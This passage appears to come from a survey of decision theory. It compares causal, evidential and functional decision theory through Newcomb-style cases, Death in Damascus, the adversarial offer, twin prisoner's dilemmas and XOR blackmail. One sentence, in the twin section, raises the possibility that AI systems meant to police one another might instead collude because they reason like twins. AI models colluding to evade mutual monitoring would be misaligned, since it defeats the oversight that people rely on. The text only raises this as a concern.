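Suppose Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05. Pressing then has a causal utility of 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10 = 5, so CDT recommends it, as it does whenever this credence is below 0.1. But if he presses, he is almost certainly a psychopath, so the button will almost certainly kill him. If we treat his death as certain given that he presses, pressing has an evidential value of −90 and not pressing has 0.

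Pressing looks good to Paul because he thinks he is probably not a psychopath, but only psychopaths press the button, and everyone who presses it dies. *Egan and Agents* reports that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly supported Egan's view that Paul shouldn't press. It also turns Lewis's complaint about ostriches against CDT, since to follow CDT Paul would have to ignore the news that pressing will probably kill him.

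Some philosophers don't think the case is a new problem for CDT. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if cases like Newcomb's problem don't refute CDT, Egan's don't either. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also defends CDT's advice by appealing to what causalists already accept about Newcomb's problem. In both cases, CDT disregards what an act indicates about something it can't influence. But a causalist can treat the cases differently, because taking both boxes always gains an extra $1,000, whereas pressing the button is evidence about whether pressing it does good or harm.

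Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection fails if we combine a certain view of what an agent's options are with a popular view of intentions. If that's right, we can't settle the dispute without deciding what a decision theory is supposed to evaluate.

### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1983 that a rational choice must be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once you suppose you have chosen it. If you suppose you have chosen one box in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, you are sure the million is there, and taking both boxes would get you another $1,000, so taking one box isn't ratifiable. If you suppose you have chosen both boxes, you are sure the opaque box is empty, and taking it alone would get you nothing. Taking both boxes is therefore ratifiable, and an evidentialist who accepts Jeffrey's requirement should take both.

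For Paul, neither act is ratifiable. If he supposes he has decided to press, pressing scores −90 and not pressing scores 0. If he supposes he has decided not to press, pressing scores 10 and not pressing still scores 0. Jeffrey's requirement rules out both acts, but as Wedgwood objects, it seems rational for Paul not to press.

The requirement can also pick out a bad act. Gallow borrows an example from Skyrms in which you must choose one of three shells, and a perfect predictor has forecast your choice:

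| | Forecast: F | Forecast: G | Forecast: H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell F | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Shell G | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Shell H | $0 | $10 | $9 |

If you choose G, you get $9 but could have had $10 from H, and vice versa. If you choose F, you get $1 and the other shells are empty. So F is the only ratifiable choice, although you would get $9 by choosing either of the others.

### Deliberating until the credences settle

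Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce have each developed versions of CDT in which the agent deliberates further instead of acting on her initial utilities. Lu (2018) describes the procedure in *On Dicing with Death*. It works like Skyrms's model of deliberation under EDT, except that the agent becomes more confident that she will choose the act with the higher causal utility. She continues until her credences stop changing.

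In Newcomb's problem, she becomes certain that she will take both boxes. In Death in Damascus, she ends up 80% sure that she will go to Aleppo, at which point both cities score 5. Let b be Paul's credence that he will press. If he is sure that psychopaths press and other people don't, b is also his credence that he is a psychopath, so pressing has a causal utility of 10 − 100b. He therefore ends up 10% sure that he will press, and both acts then score 0.

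Schwarz replies to Egan that CDT implies a rational person in Paul's position would become undecided, and unsure whether he is a psychopath, rather than decide to press.

This is better than advising Paul to press, but he still has to choose whether to press. According to Lu, William Harper thought that the agent should choose at random, with probabilities equal to her final credences, while Joyce allows her to pick any act in which she still has some credence. On either view, Paul may press the button, and once he does, he will have every reason to think that he has killed himself. If it is clear that he shouldn't press, it isn't enough for a theory to imply that he should be undecided.

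The result can also depend on where deliberation starts. In another of Gallow's examples, a fairy godmother has left a cake in whichever city she predicted a traveller would visit, and she is as accurate as Death was. If the cake is worth 10 and a is the traveller's probability of going to Aleppo, the causal utilities are 1 + 5a for Aleppo and 9 − 5a for Damascus. A traveller who starts out more than 80% sure of going to Aleppo becomes surer, goes there, and has a 60% chance of cake. One who starts out less than 80% sure goes to Damascus and has a 90% chance.

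A causalist can say that the starting credence is evidence about what the godmother predicted. Gallow accepts that it sometimes is, but points out that it needn't be. Someone who follows EDT will go to Damascus no matter how sure she was at first that she would go to Aleppo, so her starting credence is no evidence about where the cake is. Yet if that credence was above 80%, CDT implies that she chose irrationally.

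### Comparing the acts in each state

Wedgwood instead holds that our choice should depend on how the available acts compare within the circumstances we can't influence. Whether those circumstances are good or bad is irrelevant. The approach was inspired by a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which Frodo wishes that the troubles of his time had come in some other age. Gandalf answers that people can't choose their time, only what to do with it, and Wedgwood takes "time" here to stand for those circumstances.

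When there are two acts, Wedgwood takes the midpoint between their values in each state and measures how far each act is above or below it. He then averages these comparative values using credences conditional on the act, as in EDT. If Paul is a psychopath, the midpoint is −45, so pressing is 45 below it and not pressing is 45 above. If he isn't, the midpoint is 5, so pressing is 5 above it and not pressing is 5 below. Pressing is evidence that he is a psychopath, so it scores −45, while not pressing is evidence that he isn't, so it scores −5. Paul therefore shouldn't press. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $500 above the midpoint in either state and taking one is $500 below it, so you should take both.

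Gallow's rule, which Chloe reached in the dialogue about game shows, gives the same advice when there are two acts. It measures how much you would expect an act to improve on the alternative if you learned that you had chosen it:

Improvement of A over B = the sum, over every K, of P(K given A) × [V(A and K) − V(B and K)]

You should choose the act for which this figure is higher. With a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, the figures are:

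| | Better act | Other act |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Aleppo, −2 | Damascus, −8 |
| Psychopath button | Don't press, −10 | Press, −90 |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes, +1,000 | One box, −1,000 |

Wedgwood's scores are always half of these. In Death in Damascus and the button case, each act is evidence that the other would have been better, so you should choose the act by which you give up less.

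These rules can leave people with much less money than they could expect from the other act. In an example of Wedgwood's, a predictor who is almost always right has filled two boxes, and you can take only one:

| | Forecast: left | Forecast: right |
|---|---|---|
| Take left | $100 | $1,000 |
| Take right | $120 | $500 |

People who take the left box nearly always get $100 and could have had $20 more, while those who take the right box nearly always get $500 and could have had $500 more. Both rules therefore recommend the left box. Wedgwood finds this acceptable but reports that many other philosophers don't. Even someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem may hesitate here, because which box is better depends on the forecast.

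### More than two options

Wedgwood is less sure what to do when there are more than two acts. The natural way to extend the rule is to compare each act's value in a state with the average value of all the acts in that state, but then options that nobody would choose can affect the advice. Suppose you could also burn your savings or give them to a politician you despise, each worth −$1,000 whatever the forecast was. With all four options, the average is −$445 if the forecast was "left" and −$125 if it was "right". The left box now scores 100 + 445 = 545 and the right box 500 + 125 = 625, so under this rule you should take the right box, but only because the two worse options are available.

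Wedgwood suggests leaving out dominated acts and acts that you are virtually certain never to choose. Even then, adding a serious third option can change which of the other two you should prefer. Wedgwood accepts this because the theory is meant to compare an act with its alternatives, so adding an alternative creates a different choice.

Gallow compares the acts in pairs instead, but the pairs can form a cycle. Suppose a predictor who is 80% reliable has put money in one of three boxes, P, Q and R. If the predictor forecast that you would choose P, there is $50 in R. If the forecast was Q, there is $150 in P, and if it was R, there is $100 in Q. By the improvement figures, P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15.

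Gallow's solution comes from a voting system devised by Nicolaus Tideman. You accept the strongest preference first, then the next strongest, and drop any that would complete a cycle. Here you drop the preference for R over P and choose P. Under this method, adding an exact copy of an existing option never changes how you should rank the others. By contrast, a causalist who starts out thinking every option equally likely will go to Damascus for the cake if one road leads to each city, but to Aleppo if five roads lead to Aleppo.

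Gallow's rule can also recommend a dominated act, as it does in a version of the choice that Spencer and Wells described, where pressing with one hand earns a little more but makes your choice easy to predict. Many causalists will count this against the rule, since dominance was their main reason for taking both boxes. Gallow replies that whichever button you press, you have some reason to prefer another, so being dominated doesn't rule an option out. If God offered you as many days in heaven as you named, every number would be worse than a larger one, but it would still be permissible to name one.

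### The Adversarial Offer

The examples so far have relied on intuitions about which act is rational. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a follower of CDT pays for something she expects to regret buying. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer can buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. The seller's predictions are 75% accurate.

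The box the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller was wrong, so the purchase is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average. EDT therefore recommends buying nothing.

To find the causal utilities, let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller expected her to buy the first and second box, respectively, and p₀ her credence that the seller expected her to buy neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Because the three credences add to 1, these two probabilities add to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The causal utility of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. CDT therefore always recommends buying a box, even though she knows that she will expect to lose money once she has chosen it.

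Causalists answered the "why ain'cha rich?" argument by saying that people who take both boxes never had a chance at the million. That answer is less convincing here, because the buyer could have kept her dollar.

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she were right about 55% of buyers, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. Under CDT, buying one of them would still have an expected gain of at least $0.05, but buyers would lose about $0.055 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that people are about this predictable in rock-paper-scissors. By October 2020, one online program had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds against human opponents and won 61% more often than it lost.

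Gallow's rule gives Paul good advice about the button, but someone who follows it still loses money to the seller on average. Suppose the seller is also right about 75% of people who buy nothing, and that her mistakes are evenly divided between the other two predictions. Someone who buys a box expects to be $0.25 worse off than if they had bought nothing. Someone who buys nothing expects each box to contain $3 with probability 0.875, so they think buying one would have gained them $1.625 on average. The rule recommends the act that gives up less, which is to buy a box.

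Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a revision that does avoid the loss. The buyer considers several sets of credences, including some on which the first box is probably empty and some on which the second is, and judges each act by the set that makes it look worst. She then buys neither box, but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. One objection is that she refuses both bets although at least one must win. Philosophers have argued that a rational person should always accept one bet from such a pair, but followers of CDT lose money here because they accept one.

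### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she won't make the offer if the buyer pays her $0.20.

The buyer can't commit herself on Monday to refusing the boxes. If she follows CDT, she knows she will buy one on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays the $0.20. She could have kept all her money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a series of choices like hers, which guarantees a loss, a Dutch book. An evidentialist who knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the problem is Tuesday's purchase.

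In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box on Tuesday. On the version of CDT he prefers, an act must have the highest utility when the agent chooses it, not just before. No act passes this test on Tuesday, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes money on average. She then has no reason to pay on Monday, and does better than an evidentialist who buys nothing.

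But the seller may be able to foresee the buyer's choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has its source code can predict whatever it does. She can also penalise buyers who choose at random, by emptying both boxes if she sees a buyer toss a coin. Choosing a box at random then has a causal utility of about −$1, so CDT rules it out, and the buyer is back in the original situation.

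Schwarz accepts that if the seller can foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He suggests that buying nothing may still be better than buying a box, or that rationality may neither require nor forbid any of the acts. If the buyer knows that she would foolishly buy a box, it seems reasonable for her to pay $0.20 to avoid the temptation. This is a fair defence of Monday's payment, but Schwarz concedes that CDT may give no reason against Tuesday's purchase.

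Schwarz is more troubled by another sequence of choices, devised by Gallow. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box you will end up with, $100 in the next one, and a $100 debt in the one before it. Suppose you take A. If you are going to swap, A contains the debt and B is empty, so swapping makes you $40 better off. If you are going to keep A, it is empty and B contains $100, so swapping would again make you $40 better off. Under CDT, you should therefore swap whichever box you took. But if the predictor is always right, everyone who swaps loses $60, while people who keep their first box break even.

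Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts a bill in the first box only for people who are going to swap. The setup disadvantages causalists, but they might still wonder why they should pay $60 to swap a box they have just chosen.

### Dicing with Death

In 2014 Arif Ahmed added a coin to Death in Damascus. Death can predict almost perfectly which city you will choose and whether you will use a coin, but not how the coin will land. A merchant offers to toss a fair coin for a fee worth 0.1 units. If you accept, you will go to Aleppo if it lands heads and to Damascus if it lands tails. You will almost certainly die if you choose a city yourself, but you have an even chance of surviving if you use the coin.

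CDT never recommends the coin. If x is your credence that Death is in Damascus, then

U(Aleppo) = 10x

U(Damascus) = 10(1 − x)

U(coin) = 5 − 0.1 = 4.9

The first two utilities add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5. Under EDT, choosing a city yourself is worth almost nothing and the coin is worth 4.9, so you should use the coin. Gallow's rule gives the same result. If you choose a city yourself, you expect to do about 4.9 worse than if you had used the coin, but if you use the coin, you do only 0.1 worse on average than if you had gone straight to either city. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false, because using the coin is the only rational choice.

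Lu defends CDT by asking how Death makes his predictions. If you deliberate as Skyrms and Joyce describe, you end up evenly divided between Aleppo and Damascus, with no credence that you will pay for the coin. If you can then pick a city at random in your head, you don't need to pay a merchant to do it. If you can't, your final choice will still seem random to you, so it is unclear how Death could predict it.

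Lu considers two explanations of how Death could predict your choice. Death might fit statistical models to your past behaviour, but you have never faced a choice like this before. Or Death might simulate your reasoning, but the simulation would only show that you ended up undecided. These problems don't seem to rule out an accurate prediction. If whatever makes you choose one city is a physical process in your brain, Death could predict it by copying the whole brain, not just the reasoning. Oesterheld and Conitzer make a similar point about any physical agent that chooses deterministically.

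Lu also uses two penalty kicks to try to explain why the coin is so tempting. In the first, a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties watches your muscles and face to see which way you will kick. You have a gadget that randomises the direction at the last moment but leaves a small scar on your hand. You should clearly use it, because it makes what the goalkeeper has seen useless. In the second, the goalkeeper picks a side as you walk onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, but still saves 99% of penalties. Lu thinks the gadget would now only give you a scar, and that people favour Ahmed's coin because they imagine it works like the gadget in the first case.

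The second penalty is less helpful to CDT than Lu suggests. If the goalkeeper can't foresee which way the gadget will send the ball, players who use it score half the time, while those who don't use it score 1% of the time. Many people would accept a small scar for that increase.

Lu concedes that causalists will do badly against Death, but thinks that, as in Newcomb's problem, this is because their options are bad, and rationality requires only that they choose the best of them. But people who use the coin start with no better options, since everyone has one safe city and one deadly one. About half of those who use the coin reach the safe city, while almost nobody who chooses a city for themselves does.

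## Decisions shared with copies and predictors

If Death predicts where you will go by copying your brain, you and the copy go through the same reasoning. The choices of two people who think exactly alike are correlated in a similar way, even if neither tries to predict the other. Some philosophers think you should take this kind of correlation into account when you choose, but ignore one that comes from a gene.

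### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate with the other or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version in which the other player is your psychological twin. You both know that you reason in the same way from the same considerations, and each of you cares only about your own money. Your payoffs are:

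| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Your twin is in another room, so your choice can't affect theirs. Defecting gets you $1,000 more whatever your twin does, so CDT recommends it. Your twin reasons the same way, and you each leave with $1,000. Under EDT you should cooperate, because cooperating is evidence that your twin will too, and then you each get $1 million.

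These are the figures from Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same. transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *One David Lewis defects on another*, explains why using an example of two identical robots in separate rooms. Each room has a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. A robot's opaque box holds $1 million if the other robot takes only its own opaque box, and is otherwise empty. Cooperating therefore means taking only the opaque box, and defecting means taking both. Nobody forecasts the robots' choices, but in Lewis's general version of Newcomb's problem, a twin's deliberation can replace the forecast.

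Even if the twin is an imperfect copy, EDT recommends cooperating when the probability that the other player chooses as you do, whichever choice you make, is above 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. The same reasoning applies if your choice is correlated with those of very many distant agents. Neal thinks the usual prisoner's dilemma is more like the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which your choice is evidence about what people in general do. Neal recommends defecting, and also not voting in a large election, on the usual assumptions about what people want, but notes that these assumptions leave out most people's actual motives.

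As in Newcomb's problem, much of the disagreement is about what would have happened if you had chosen differently. According to transhumanist_atom_understander, if either of the two defecting robots had cooperated, the other would have too, but Lewis would deny this.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* connects this to two ways of imagining a change in your policy. Suppose you and your opponent are programs compiled from the same source code on two machines. If you imagine a change only to the compiled program on your machine, your opponent's choice stays the same, and you should defect. If you instead imagine the code compiling differently everywhere, your opponent's choice changes with yours, and you should cooperate. People who imagine different changes can agree about everything that actually happens on both machines, so watching the machines wouldn't settle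 their disagreement.

The case is less far-fetched for software than for people, since anyone with a program's code can copy or inspect it. Some proposals for making AI systems safe rely on several systems policing one another, but the paper points out that systems that reasoned as cooperating twins do might collude instead.

### Acts, dispositions and policies

Discussions of these cases often conflate three questions: which act is best now, which disposition is best to have, and which policy you would have bound yourself to in advance. The answers can differ, as in an example from Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Being left behind would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

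Once the hitchhiker is in the city, keeping the money leaves her $1,000 better off. Both CDT and EDT recommend keeping it, because paying can't affect the rescue and gives her no new evidence about it. But she is better off being disposed to pay. If the driver is 99% accurate about both kinds of people, someone who will pay loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and someone who won't loses 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. If she could sign an enforceable contract to pay while still in the desert, she should sign it.

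A policy specifies what you do in each situation you might face, while a disposition can also include how you reach your decisions. Suppose a mind reader gives a million dollars to everyone who uses EDT to make decisions. The best disposition is then to be an evidentialist, but binding yourself to act as evidentialists do wouldn't earn you the money.

Causalists answer that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. Suppose a pill would make you take one box from a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Before the prediction, taking the pill would raise your expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so CDT recommends paying up to $979,000 for it. After the prediction, the pill would only make you leave $1,000 behind, so CDT recommends refusing it even if it is free. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it standard lore among decision theorists that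 it is sometimes better to be irrational. For example, blackmailers are likely to avoid someone known to be irrational enough to refuse to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that a correct theory of rationality should recommend its own use. Under CDT, people should stop following the theory in future problems of this kind, but keep following it where the prediction has already been made. Some causalists, including Joyce, accept this. Their position is at least consistent, since taking a pill to stop following CDT is a different act from taking the boxes and has different effects.

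The argument that an act is rational because it comes from a profitable disposition also proves too much. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine a predictor who rewards people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. They reply that this predictor unfairly rewards a way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what it expects people to do. But they don't define a fair problem exactly, and they admit that doing so is hard. For example, if someone punishes everyone who makes the same choice as a copy of you, you will always lose, even though the punishment depends only on what people do.

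The best argument FDT's defenders give against treating the two kinds of correlation alike relies on CDT's own advice. Suppose a causalist can bind herself, before the predictor examines her, to taking one box, and can also bind herself to giving up smoking in the smoking lesion case. She should accept the first commitment, which makes the million more likely, and refuse the second, which does nothing for her health. So even by a causalist's standards, a predictor differs from a lesion. FDT also applies this distinction when she chooses the act itself.

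### How functional decision theory works

Under FDT, you think of your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes your beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. Two working calculators will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither influences the other. In the same way, your twin reaches the same decision as you, and so does an accurate model of you in a predictor's mind.

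Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It includes ordinary causal dependence, as when a scribe writes down a calculator's answer, but excludes coincidences. If two calculators happen to be pink, replacing the first with a green one wouldn't change the colour of the second.

An agent who follows FDT goes through these steps:

1. She takes each available act in turn and supposes that her decision function returns that act in her present situation.
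2. She works out what else would be different, including the choices of her copies and the forecasts of anyone who models her.
3. She leaves everything else as it is and calculates the expected utility of the result.
4. She performs the act with the highest figure.

In symbols, the score of an act A is

the sum, over every outcome O, of P(O given do(my decision function returns A)) × u(O)

This is the formula for CDT based on interventions, except that the agent imagines intervening on the function and not on the act.

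In Newcomb's problem, FDT gives the same scores as EDT, so it recommends taking one box. Between perfect twins, it scores cooperating at 1,000,000 and defecting at 1,000. In the cold bath example, the gene doesn't run or predict the woman's decision function, so FDT gives the same scores as CDT and recommends not taking the bath. FDT therefore recommends only some of the acts that are good signs but that a causalist thinks do harm, depending on where the correlation comes from.

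In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe a case where they think the best act is one that causalists consider dominated. Death, now a perfect predictor, is waiting wherever he expects you to go. You can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus, or climb Mount Olympus, where people who die get to talk to the gods.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
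| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Either city is better than Olympus wherever Death is, so CDT rules out Olympus, and its followers die with a payoff of 0. FDT and EDT recommend Olympus, for a payoff of 500. Gallow's improvement rule doesn't recommend Olympus, because someone who goes to Aleppo expects to get 1 more than she would have on Olympus, while someone who climbs Olympus expects to get 500 less than she would have in Aleppo.

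FDT's recommendation can depend on how the predictor works. In another example from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, 99% of people with blue eyes take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT takes both, because the forecast doesn't depend on her reasoning. By the same standard, she should take both boxes from Neal's predictor, which sorts people by height and brain volume, although EDT recommends taking only one.

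FDT also treats observations in an unusual way. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put the million in the second box only if it expected you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. You see the million. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, since your choice can no longer affect or indicate what is there. FDT recommends taking one. You suppose that your function returns "both boxes" when you see the million, and conclude that the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the second box empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and you would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty, the score is

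0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 for taking one box on seeing the million, and

0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 for taking both.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker's decision in the city has the same structure, and FDT recommends that she pay. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes are responding to the details of the stories.

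*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* separates two features of FDT. FDT advises cooperating with a twin because it treats the twin's choice as a logical consequence of your own. When the boxes are transparent, it advises leaving the extra $1,000 because it doesn't update on what you see, and a version of CDT that chose a policy without updating would give the same advice. You could therefore accept the first feature without the second, and cooperate with your twin but take the extra $1,000 when you can see the million.

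FDT also has a version in which an agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Each of 1,000 identical agents can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000. The agents can't choose at random, so unless they differ in some way, they either all volunteer and lose $1 each or all decline and get nothing.

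Now suppose that each agent has a different serial number and knows it. The policy "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does" gives 999 of them $1 million each, an average of nearly $999,000 per agent. Any other number would work just as well, so agents who choose policies before taking account of their numbers can adopt this one if they all break ties in the same way. loops thinks that agents who followed the version for single acts would treat the others' choices as independent of their own, and that nobody would volunteer.

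Number 1 loses a dollar and gains nothing. She would have agreed to the policy before she knew her number, but not afterwards. So it isn't enough to ask which policy someone would have committed to, because the answer depends on how much she knew at the time.

### The letter about termites

The problem called XOR blackmail tests whether a theory can tell good news from good results. "XOR" is a logician's term for "one or the other but not both". A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what she would do if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends her the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

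1. She has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
2. She has termites and won't pay.

She has just received the letter, which explains all this. We can assume the forecast is perfect. If she pays, she has no termites, so paying has an evidential value of −1,000. If she refuses, she has termites, so refusing has an evidential value of −1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying.

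But paying does nothing about the termites. Let c be her credence that she has them, now that she has received the letter. Then

U(pay) = −1,000,000c − 1,000

U(refuse) = −1,000,000c

so CDT recommends refusing. FDT also recommends refusing, but for a different reason. The output of her decision function makes a difference to whether she receives the letter, but not to whether she has termites. If p is the chance of termites before any letter arrives, the average losses are

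Paying policy: 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

Refusing policy: 1,000,000p

Paying costs 1,000(1 − p) more, because a homeowner who would pay receives the letter whenever she has no termites. *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts the extra cost at the full $1,000, which is slightly too high because someone who would pay gets no letter if she has termites. With 10,000 homeowners and a 1% chance of termites, the results are:

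| | Homes with termites | Letters sent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone would pay | 100 | 9,900 | $10,990 |
| Everyone would refuse | 100 | 100 | $10,000 |

An evidentialist can point out that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1 million. But this is only because the predictor writes to payers whose houses are sound and refusers whose houses are infested. The same number of houses have termites either way. Before any letter arrives, EDT recommends that the homeowner commit to refusing, and spend up to $990 to do so, as long as the commitment is not evidence about termites. So evidentialists, like causalists, can wish they had bound themselves to a policy and then act against it.

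The tickle defence doesn't help here. Yudkowsky and Soares note that someone who follows EDT pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly, because the letter and the payment together guarantee that she has no termites. The exception is someone already certain that she will refuse, because she has no credence conditional on paying.

This case counts strongly against EDT, much like the case of the prisoner John, who pays to make a warning light less alarming. But this case doesn't favour FDT over CDT, since both recommend refusing.

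FDT disagrees with CDT and EDT about more ordinary blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing you $1,000,000, unless you pay $1,000 within a day. She starts the program only if she predicts that you will pay, and she has started it. CDT and EDT recommend paying. Under FDT, you compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 on the rare occasions when she wrongly predicts that you will pay. FDT recommends refusing if she makes that mistake less than 0.1% of the time, even though the program is already running.

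### Whether FDT gives good advice

Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms. In his version of the blackmail case, paying $1 would save you from ruin, and you are certain you will never face such a situation again. FDT still recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

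Schwarz also questions the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people who face the same demand, those who pay do better, though followers of FDT may receive fewer demands over their whole lives. He thinks it makes sense for an engineer designing an agent to compare whole lives, but the result depends on the agent's surroundings, and an engineer who expected someone to punish followers of FDT wouldn't build one.

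Schwarz suggests that the engineer could instead change what the agent cares about. Suppose two clones each get 5 years in prison if both confess and 1 year if neither does. If only one confesses, the one who confesses goes free and the other gets 10 years. A clone who minds the other's years as much as her own will stay silent, because her silence cuts their total from 10 years to 2 if the other is silent and leaves it at 10 if the other confesses. CDT then recommends silence, and it also recommends that someone who is proud enough refuse blackmail. This is a good reply to the claim that people need FDT to live together successfully, but it doesn't settle what two selfish clones should do.

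In another of Schwarz's examples, you are deciding whether to have a child. You know that having one would make your life miserable, but you value existing, even miserably. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you might never have existed, so FDT recommends having one. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* quotes the blogger Heighn's reply that the comparison with CDT is unfair because the example specifies that the father followed FDT. The example may therefore not be a fair test of which theory's followers do better, but FDT's advice still looks bad, since you already exist and having the child would only make you miserable.

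### Whether FDT is well defined

A more basic problem arises in the first step, when the agent supposes that her decision function returns each act. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, illustrates it with a function f that returns act b for input x. To compare b with c, the agent must ask what would happen if f(x) were c. But that is mathematically impossible, just as 6,288 + 1,048 couldn't equal anything but 7,336.

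Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on her function's output. They think the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. They also argue that causalists are no better off in a deterministic world, where an agent must consider acts that she can't perform.

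Neither reply is fully convincing. A mathematician may not know whether the conjecture is true, but an agent who understands FDT can be almost certain that it returns "one box" and must still suppose that it returns "both". And a causalist who supposes that she acts differently needs to imagine only a different past or a small violation of the laws of nature, not different mathematics.

Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the second box would both be empty and contain a million. It is also unclear which other facts the agent may keep, such as whether her function would still return the same acts in other problems if it returned a different act in this one. Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't just suppose that she is the kind of person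 who chooses a certain act, which is at least possible.

jessicata, in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (October 2026), argues that the problem is philosophical as well as difficult, and has no solution because it isn't well posed. The post is about what would be true if a computation had a different result from its actual one, and it assumes a mathematical theory, such as standard arithmetic, that can prove what any program that halts will return. In such a theory, supposing a different output contradicts a theorem. jessicata thinks there are no facts of the kind FDT needs, so the theory is ill-defined. The criticism applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, not to every theory that resembles it.

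The standard examples specify what depends on the agent's reasoning, so we can work out FDT's advice without a general account of such dependence. But real people are only partly alike. Suppose someone makes the same choice as you 70% of the time, partly because you reason alike and partly because you had similar upbringings. You can apply EDT knowing only the 70% figure, and CDT without knowing even that. To apply FDT, you would have to know how much of the agreement comes from shared reasoning, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that there is not yet a theory of when two decision procedures are similar enough. Until there is one, FDT gives no definite advice in many of the cases where people might want to use it.

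### When you might be the simulation

Neal thinks that CDT can recommend taking one box, with no need for FDT. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor must simulate each participant's thoughts. According to functionalism, whether something has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of, so the simulation would be conscious and its experience would be just like the real participant's. When you are deciding, then, you don't know whether you are the participant or the simulation. If you are the simulation, your choice influences what goes in the box.

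Let s be your credence that you are the simulation, and suppose that you care about how much the real participant gets. If you are the simulation, taking one box adds $1,000,000 to the real participant's winnings. If you are the real participant, taking both boxes adds $1,000 to your own. One box has the higher causal utility when

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

which is true if s is above about 0.001. With one simulation and no way of telling which you are, s would presumably be about 0.5.

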